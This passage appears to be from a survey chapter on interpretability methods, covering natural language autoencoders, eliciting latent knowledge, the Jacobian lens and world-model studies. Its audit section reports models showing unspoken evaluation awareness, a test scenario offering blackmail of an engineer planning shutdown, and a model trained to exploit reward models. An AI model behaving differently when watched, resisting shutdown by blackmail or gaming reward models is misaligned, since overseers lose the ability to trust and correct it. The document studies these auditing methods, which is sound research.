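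However, such tests can reveal only the effects that someone has chosen to measure. If the feature mainly caused a kind of harm that nobody had thought of, the tests might not detect it.

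## Putting activations into ordinary language

Researchers usually find a feature and then describe it. In some newer methods, they instead train a language model to describe a whole activation in ordinary sentences, without first listing its features. If a description could capture everything in the activation, researchers could read a model's internal state directly, and gaps in a dictionary of latents would matter much less. But it is hard to tell whether a fluent description comes from what the model represents or is just what a sensible reader would guess.

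### Two reporters that give the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, but people watching the footage would see only a diamond.

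The developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Training could produce either a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the footage.

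| Case | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they get the same training loss. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. The example shows that this kind of training could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, and they assume a predictor whose reasoning is much tidier than that of real networks.

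*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* aims for much less than a complete translation. In narrow elicitation, as the paper calls it, the reporter only has to answer questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. It doesn't have to explain new concepts, so even a perfect solution would leave untranslated any concepts that people lack.

Rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state might favour the direct translator over a human simulator, which ignores most of that state, but it does not guarantee a direct translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter could use the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the many situations that would fit the footage. Its answers would then depend on the state without translating it. The same problem arises for methods that judge a description by how much information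 it carries.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the SAE's sparse code with a piece of text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study:

1. The researchers record an activation $h$ from one layer and scale it to length 1.
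2. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with $h$ inserted in place of one token. It writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, $R(z)$.
4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the error $\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$.

The reconstructor learns by comparing its estimate with the real activation. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

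A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation as an input token, because it has never received one. The researchers therefore first train both parts on descriptions from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and says what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The variance explained is about 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage and between 0.6 and 0.8 after joint training.

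The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write what Claude would guess, much as the human simulator in the thought experiment gives the answers a person would. Any further insight has to come from joint training, and the training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers rely on the warm start and a penalty for drifting too far to keep the verbalizer's text in ordinary language.

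They also checked whether the verbalizer was encoding information in its choice of words rather than in their meaning. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor uses the meaning of the text, but not that the text is accurate.

### What the descriptions contributed to audits

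Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when "champagne" replaced "vodka". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions kept naming the language of the eventual reply and hardly mentioned others. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and when they looked for such data, they found it.

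In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the original problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's output did.

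The hardest finding to check concerns evaluation awareness, a model's representation of its situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, reports signs of it on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. In the second test, the model never mentioned suspecting a test in its output. The rate in ordinary claude.ai conversations was below 1%.

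These percentages depend on an arbitrary choice. The researchers described 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description mentioned a test. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count ($1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$). The rates in real use suggest that such mistakes were too rare to explain the results on the two tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made the prompts in 11 evaluations more realistic, for example by rewriting a chemistry exam question as a message from someone in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11. It also rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. They conclude that the measure is useful for comparing conditions but doesn't give the probability that the model assigns to being tested.

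In one evaluation, the NLA missed suspicions that the model had written out. The scenario gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model often wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned this less often. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains part of the gap, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

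An NLA's findings also depend on which layer it reads. In an auditing exercise, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found this motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, against less than 3% for agents with other tools. That NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through never mentioned reward models, although they did mention some of the odd behaviours that the motive caused. Someone who had tried only the later layer could have concluded that the model had no such motive.

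### How often the descriptions are false

NLAs often confabulate, meaning that they invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the claims in each description with the text that the model had read. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than claims about specifics:

| Type of claim | Example | Share the text supported |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
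| Entity | The text names a particular historical figure | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

About a third of the claims about themes were false, as were roughly three quarters of the claims about specifics. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, an NLA might name a real collection of Korean records that the text never mentioned.

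True claims are more likely than false ones to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also damages the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. Repetition might be a misleading sign of truth for claims about what the model is thinking, because a verbalizer that tends to attribute a particular motive to models would do so at many tokens.

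All these error rates are for claims about the text the model read, which researchers can check. Nobody knows the error rate for claims about a model's reasoning or suspicions. It could be lower, if the verbalizer mostly invents details that the activation doesn't store. It could also be higher, because a false claim about a motive, unlike one about the text, may not conflict with anything researchers can look up. The Opus 4.6 findings are credible mainly because of evidence from outside the NLA.

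### Starting from false descriptions

A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, tested how much an NLA depends on Claude's initial guesses. The researchers used Anthropic's published code and changed only the descriptions in the warm start.

Joint training quickly removed irrelevant additions to the descriptions. When every initial description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 steps. Praise for Carthage spread throughout the descriptions took a little longer to remove, but after 200 steps fewer than 1% of descriptions mentioned the city. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor take space from words that do. These results show that joint training can correct some faults in the warm start.

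It did much less to correct falsehoods. In another version, the researchers asked Claude for descriptions that were related to the text but entirely false. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the resulting NLA's claims on 1,000 new texts. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text, and partly true claims got partial credit.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
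| Variance explained after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two versions ended up explaining almost the same amount of variance, but one produced about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Joint training also made the normal version's claims less truthful than they had been after the warm start.

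The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true words supply most of the information used in the reconstruction. Even when Claude was trying to write falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Earlier experiments had found that the final paragraph of a description, which concerns the last token, matters far more to the reconstruction than the others. An NLA trained to write only that paragraph reached a variance explained of 0.67.

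The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If Claude tends to make one kind of false statement about recipes and another about sport, the reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which subject. It can then use the text as a code without relying on its literal meaning.

A short calculation shows that reconstruction can't rule this out. Let $V$ be the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor. Take any rule $\pi$ that swaps descriptions one for one, such as replacing every description of a recipe with one of a football match and vice versa. Now define a new pair:

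$$V'(h) = \pi(V(h)), \qquad R'(z) = R(\pi^{-1}(z))$$

The new reconstructor undoes the swap before doing its work, so

$$R'(V'(h)) = R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))) = R(V(h))$$

The new pair has exactly the same reconstruction error, but its descriptions are wrong about every recipe and every match. The meanings of the words are therefore not identifiable from the reconstruction error. Paraphrasing wouldn't expose such a code either, since a paraphrase of a false description of a football match would still be about football. The starting point does favour the ordinary meanings, because both parts begin as language models, which already use words in the ordinary way, and the warm start usually consists of true descriptions.

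The experiment used one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number Anthropic used for the same model. Even its normal version made far fewer true claims than the NLA for Opus 4.6, so we can't assume that a false start would do equally well on a large model. But the Opus 4.6 NLA's variance explained was only 0.61, lower than in either Qwen version, so a better reconstruction score is a poor reason to trust one NLA's descriptions more than another's.

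### Which internal states a model can report

An NLA may also have trouble with information that the model itself can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, meaning that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it in the activations. The researchers don't know how much of its own activity a model can't describe.

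Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, study a related question: which parts of an activation the model is ready to talk about. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ would affect the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over tokens and a thousand prompts:

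$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the step that turns the final layer into word predictions gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. An activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point, though not necessarily right away. This is what "verbalizable" means here. Averaging over many prompts filters out effects that occur only in one context.

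There are more of these directions than dimensions, so with enough of them one could rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25:

$$h = \sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w + r, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le 25$$

Here $v_w$ is the direction for token $w$, $S$ is the small set of tokens in use, and $r$ is the remainder. The J-space is the set of all points the sum can reach without $r$. In the layers where it carries meaningful content, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

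This small share strongly affects what the model reports and how it reasons. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

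The researchers also split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and before it answered, they swapped one part of that item's representation for the corresponding part of another item's. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the outside part.

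### What lies outside the J-space

Many ordinary tasks depend little on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or grammar judgements, but severely impaired multi-step reasoning, summarising and translation.

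Anthropic says that most of what a language model does, including grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. The claim about simple facts needs some qualification, because scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also dropped sharply after the J-space was removed. Scores on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to recognise the right answer, dropped much less.

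People may be able to put into words much of the 90% of an activation that lies outside the J-space. When the model wraps a line of text at the right width, it tracks the line's length, but no number appears in the J-space. If someone asks how long the line is, the number appears there and the model reports it. "The length of the line" describes what the model was tracking even before anyone asked. The 10% figure therefore measures the share of an activation in the form that the model uses for its own reports.

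The NLA results support the same conclusion, since reconstructions from text explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. This isn't directly comparable to the J-space figure, because the J-space decomposition can only add up a few fixed directions, and Gurnee and colleagues subtract the share that random directions would explain. An NLA's reconstructor is most of a language model and can infer a great deal from a short text.

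The lens also misses some concepts that the model could report, because the lens has one direction for each token and many concepts take several tokens to name. For "black hole" it might show only "black". Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use such fragments as clues. The model generates phrases that begin with the fragment, and their method scores each phrase by how well a representation of it matches the activation. They tested the method on 2,400 prompts that hint at a concept without naming it. With the Jacobian lens, the right phrase ranked in the top ten in at least one tested layer for 36.6% of prompts, averaged over five open-weight models.

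Most of the failures occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When Gong and colleagues added it themselves, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. As with probes, confirming a concept that someone has already named is much easier than discovering an unnamed one.

Even a lens that covered every phrase would return only a list. Gurnee and colleagues point out that seeing "spider", "legs" and "eight" together doesn't show how the model relates them. The difference between "the user is deceiving the model" and "the model is deceiving the user" could be crucial in an audit, but both might produce the same words in the lens. They also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, as fluent Spanish does.

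### What an accurate reconstruction from text establishes

Words can always express a model's internal state completely in a trivial sense, because a text could list all 4,000 numbers in an activation. The list would give a perfect reconstruction and anyone could read it, but it wouldn't explain anything. The useful question is whether a description can be short, true and complete at the same time.

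As with sets of internal states, there are far more possible activations than short descriptions. The activations that actually occur are much less varied, so a short text might still be enough to describe each one. But current NLAs are far from achieving this, since they leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained.

A description could score highly and still be incomplete, even if every sentence in it were true. The verbalizer has limited space, and training encourages it to use that space for whatever reduces the error most, so it would seldom mention a faint or rare feature. The reconstructor can also restore things that the text leaves out. If a description mentions a recipe from Lyon, the reconstructor can add the model's usual features for France and for cooking, even though neither word is in the text. A feature for deceiving users could therefore be present in the activation and in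 the reconstruction, yet absent from the text that an auditor reads.

An accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation. To test whether a phrase also means what it appears to mean, researchers can edit it and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet that Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". This is reasonable evidence that the description captured the planned rhyme.

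When they instead replaced the original activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be lost in an imperfect reconstruction. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement, made at the layer that earlier work had linked to planning rhymes, consistently produced "mouse".

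## Whether a model's concepts describe the world correctly

Someone could translate every concept in a model into plain words and still be describing a model that is wrong about the world. Ptolemy's astronomy is a useful comparison. It put the Earth at the centre and had each planet move around a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger one. Three separate questions apply to it:

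- Does part of the system track something real? Yes, because a planet's place on its circles matched its place in the sky fairly well.
- Does anything use that part? Yes, astronomers calculated with epicycles for centuries.
- Is the picture right? No, because the planets go around the Sun.

A complete description of Ptolemy's system has to include the epicycles. Replacing them with ellipses would make the description less accurate, even though ellipses better describe how the planets move.

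The same is true of a network. Fingers are not part of a fish, but a complete description of the classifier that recognised fish this way has to include its use of fingers.

Researchers can use a probe to show that a network's internal state tracks something, and an intervention to show that the network uses that information. To check whether the information is correct, they also need to know the right answer. Most studies of world models, which are internal structures that represent how part of the world is arranged, therefore use board games, street maps or orbits.

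### Board states in networks that play Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network had eight layers and trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and there are far too many possible games to memorise.

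Li and colleagues nevertheless recovered the board from the activations. They used nonlinear probes, which are powerful enough that the probes themselves might have computed the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Nanda and colleagues with resolving this doubt in the study mentioned earlier, where linear probes distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's.

The intervention is the stronger evidence. Li and colleagues edited the activations to represent a different board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. According to *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), some of these boards could never occur in ordinary play, so the network can't have learned how to handle them from its training games. The network represents the board mostly correctly and uses that representation to predict moves.

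Karvonen and colleagues use such networks to measure an SAE's coverage. They list facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and find the latent that best detects each one. They score that latent with $F_1$, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, and then take the average:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(\text{latent } i,\ g)$$

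For chess, the set $G$ includes 768 facts about which piece is on which square. Researchers can use it to calculate coverage for a network that learned its own concepts, which is rarely possible. But these facts about the board may not be the network's concepts. Suppose a similar list for Othello used "black" and "white" while the network used "mine" and "theirs". A latent that matched the network's "mine" perfectly would be active for black discs on half of the turns and white discs on the other half, so it would score only about 0.5 as a detector of black discs. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on researchers' preconceptions. If a network's concepts described the world incorrectly, a dictionary that captured them perfectly could score badly.

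### Places and dates in language models

The best-known evidence of world models in language models comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024). They gave Llama-2 models the names of places and historical figures, and trained linear probes to predict the places' coordinates and the figures' dates from the activations. For places around the world, the predictions explained 88% to 91% of the variation in coordinates, as measured by $R^2$. Gurnee and Tegmark called the results "the basic ingredients of a world model".

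An $R^2$ of 0.91 still leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{1 - 0.91} = 0.3$ times the standard deviation of the true values. If the longitudes of the places had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error would be 21 degrees, roughly the difference in longitude between Madrid and Vienna.

The larger dispute is over how much of this a model needs to work out. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. No network processes the name. The vectors for the words in it are just averaged:

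| | Places | Historical figures |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the dataset | 39,585 | 37,539 |
| What the probe predicts | Coordinates | Year of death |
| $R^2$ from static word vectors | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

Word associations can hold this much information because texts about places in one region share vocabulary about language, culture and weather. Llama-2 did considerably better, but Barenholtz found that it did so mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Every method ordered items poorly within a country or century. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people who share a name, matched Llama-2-7B at predicting year of death.

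Successful decoding therefore doesn't show that a model has learned more than word associations. But a map learned from word associations can still be accurate. Someone could draw a rough map of Europe by noting which cities travel books mention together. The poor ordering within countries is a better reason to doubt the accuracy of the model's map, though that result comes from names shown on their own, and a model might represent finer positions when a question requires them. Barenholtz's comparison doesn't include causal evidence, so it doesn't affect the conclusion about Othello, which is based on interventions.

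### The street map implied by taxi routes

The best-known evidence against accurate world models comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street, and used records of taxi rides to choose origins and destinations. Each training example gave the origin, the destination and a list of directions, such as "north" or "southwest". They trained some networks on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some on random walks.

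All the networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their preferred next turns were legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Legal next moves are weak evidence that a model represents the board correctly, as Vafa and colleagues show with a simplified version of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

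They therefore looked at longer continuations, using two tests. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes in different situations and checks whether the network allows the right different ones. They also forced the networks to take random detours:

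| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

Finally, they drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when an illegal turn required it. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added such errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one.

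The compression test is strict. A pair of routes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a turn that the network gives a probability below 1% after the other route. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of failing, half of the pairs would fail ($0.977^{30} \approx 0.5$). So the random-walk network's score of 0.50 doesn't mean that it gets half of all continuations wrong. The detour results are harder to dismiss, at least for the networks trained on shortest routes.

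The kind of training data also mattered in Othello. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the networks' own moves, the network trained on random games completed 97% of games legally, compared with 5% for the one trained on championship games. Good players reach only a small and unusual set of positions, so a network can predict their moves without learning how the board works in general.

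### An accurate map that the network misreads

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found a map of Manhattan inside the random-walk network (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). They averaged activations to extract a direction in activation space for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy on new data.

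They then tested whether the network used this information:

- They changed the position represented in the activations to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move led to the destination in at least one case.
- They read off which moves each intersection's direction favoured. The set exactly matched the legal moves for 99.4% of intersections.
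- They inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets they tested, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to superposition. The network stores 4,516 intersection directions, and 90% of their variance lies in 244 dimensions, so the directions interfere. When the signal for the current position is weak, the signal for another intersection can be stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Many of these mix-ups don't cause illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

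The strange map came from routes that made such errors more likely. These routes typically started 32 moves from their destinations, while training rides started 9 moves away. The network made an illegal move in 8.5% of these longer rides. Removing the interference among position signals reduced the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

Failing the compression test also turned out not to show that a network's map is confused. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. Moving the destination farther away reduced the score from 0.983 to 0.167, even though the network still almost always represented the position correctly.

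This is a convincing reply to the claim that the random-walk network lacks a street map. It shows that researchers can't infer from a model's mistakes that it lacks the relevant concepts. However, the detailed analysis concerns the network that had done best on the earlier tests. The networks trained on shortest routes failed far more often, and they may really have poor maps. Even a network with an accurate map is unreliable for navigation if it sometimes uses the map incorrectly.

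*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer on the same random walks with a different objective and reconstructed a more accurate map from the transformer's routes. Given the later findings, the new objective may have improved how the network tracks its position without changing its internal map much.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

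Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits discovers the law behind them. Kepler had described the orbits accurately as ellipses before Newton explained them with a force:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

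They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on 100 small datasets of new quantities that depend on masses, relative positions and velocities. They reasoned that a network that already represents these properties should learn such quantities easily. But the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the formula was

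$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which doesn't involve distance at all. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the search could find it.

The strange formulas don't show that the network calculates cosines of cosines. The program searches for a short formula that fits a set of predictions, and if the predictions are poor, the formula may be meaningless. The comparison method also received the relevant quantities directly. A network could represent them in a form that a little fine-tuning doesn't use, much as the taxi network had a map that it didn't always use correctly.

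When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the Othello board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that the network distinguishes positions mainly by which moves are legal. But when they fine-tuned a transformer to predict which colour had more discs, earlier training on Othello raised its accuracy from 75% to 96%, so the transformer had learned something useful about the board beyond the legal moves.

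They also ran a small test on three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. These models could state Newton's law if asked, so the test is better evidence about whether they recognised when to apply the law than about whether they had the concept. The result may not hold for newer models.

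### Ellipses and forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the network received its data. The 2025 experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring bins were no more similar than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and a linear probe on its token vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't calculate distances well, let alone forces.

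Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and probed for the quantities in Newton's account and in Kepler's:

| Positions the network can see | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
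| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

The network seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve when it is given a long history of positions, but it represents something much closer to Newton's force when it is given only two. Its predictions were more accurate with the long history, so selecting for accuracy alone would have favoured fitting ellipses.

Neither picture is false. The simulated planets do move in ellipses, so the long-history network describes their paths correctly, even if it lacks a clear representation of what causes them. Its ontology doesn't match Newton's, but that makes it incomplete rather than wrong.

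The experiment is also easier than the original. All its orbits have the same gravitational constant and central mass, so the force magnitude is $1/r^2$, which depends only on the planet's current position, whereas the earlier network also had to infer masses. Liu and colleagues only used probes, so they haven't shown that either network uses the quantities they found.

### Good outputs from disorderly internals

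A model can also get the right answers from badly organised concepts. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues proposed that this is common, which they called the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unrelated pieces. It is entangled if the network mixes things that ought to be separate, so that changing one disturbs the others.

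Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software made random changes to the networks behind them. The researchers used ordinary training to produce other networks that drew nearly identical pictures.

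In the Picbreeder skull network, many neurons responded to meaningful parts of the picture, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the conventionally trained network, the neurons formed a patchwork, and changing weights distorted the skull in ways that made little sense.

If large models have fractured representations, a complete list of their features might contain dozens of narrow rules where a person would expect one concept. A researcher who found one of these rules might mistake it for the whole concept, but removing that rule would change the model's behaviour only in some situations. Earlier work cited in the 2025 study of orbits described networks for Othello and arithmetic as using a "bag of heuristics", which also suggests fractured representations.

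But a network that learns only one picture never has to draw the mouth and eyes in another arrangement, so its training doesn't push it to separate them. Training on thousands of faces would. The taxi network, which trained on many routes, used a fairly orderly map. The skull example shows that correct outputs don't guarantee tidy concepts, but it is weak evidence about how tidy the concepts in large language models are.

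### The argument that capable models converge

Some researchers expect models to form more accurate concepts as they become more capable. They argue that the world's structure makes certain concepts useful for predicting many different things. When a model has to make many kinds of predictions, fewer sets of concepts work for all of them, so capable models should all end up with those useful concepts.

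John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls one version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. He expects a wide range of minds to discover summaries that omit most of a system's details but still predict its effects on its surroundings, and he thinks many human concepts are summaries of this kind. For example, predicting what a box of gas will do to its surroundings requires knowing its temperature and pressure, but not the position of every molecule.

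Wentworth and David Lorell have given the idea a mathematical form. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two batches of tosses of the same biased coin. A summary $\Lambda$, such as the coin's bias, is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Once someone knows $\Lambda$, the first batch gives no further information about the second.
- Someone could work out $\Lambda$ from either batch alone.

With long batches, the bias comes very close to meeting both conditions. Now suppose another observer uses a different natural summary, $\Lambda'$. By the second condition, $\Lambda'$ can be written as $f(X_1)$ and also as $h(X_2)$. By the first condition, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so $f(X_1)$ and $h(X_2)$ are too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself given $\Lambda$, which is possible only if $\Lambda'$ doesn't vary once $\Lambda$ is fixed. So $\Lambda$ determines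 $\Lambda'$, and by the same argument $\Lambda'$ determines $\Lambda$. The two observers therefore have the same concept, perhaps under different names.

This proves that natural summaries agree, but not that the world has many of them or that models learn them. In 2024, Huh and colleagues offered evidence from real models for what they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Pierucci and colleagues describe it as the claim that increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes. For example, Huh and colleagues reported that better language models matched image models more closely in which items they represented as similar.

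Scores for this kind of agreement can rise with model size for uninteresting reasons. Take two unrelated networks that respond to each of $n$ inputs with $d$ random numbers. Centred kernel alignment, a common score, compares the networks' tables of similarities between all pairs of inputs, including each input's similarity to itself. For these random networks, the standard version of the score comes out at roughly

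$$\frac{d}{d + n}$$

With 1,000 inputs, the score is about 0.2 for networks with 250 dimensions and 0.8 for networks with 4,000. With 4,000 dimensions, each input is similar to almost no input except itself, so the two tables look alike even though the networks share nothing.

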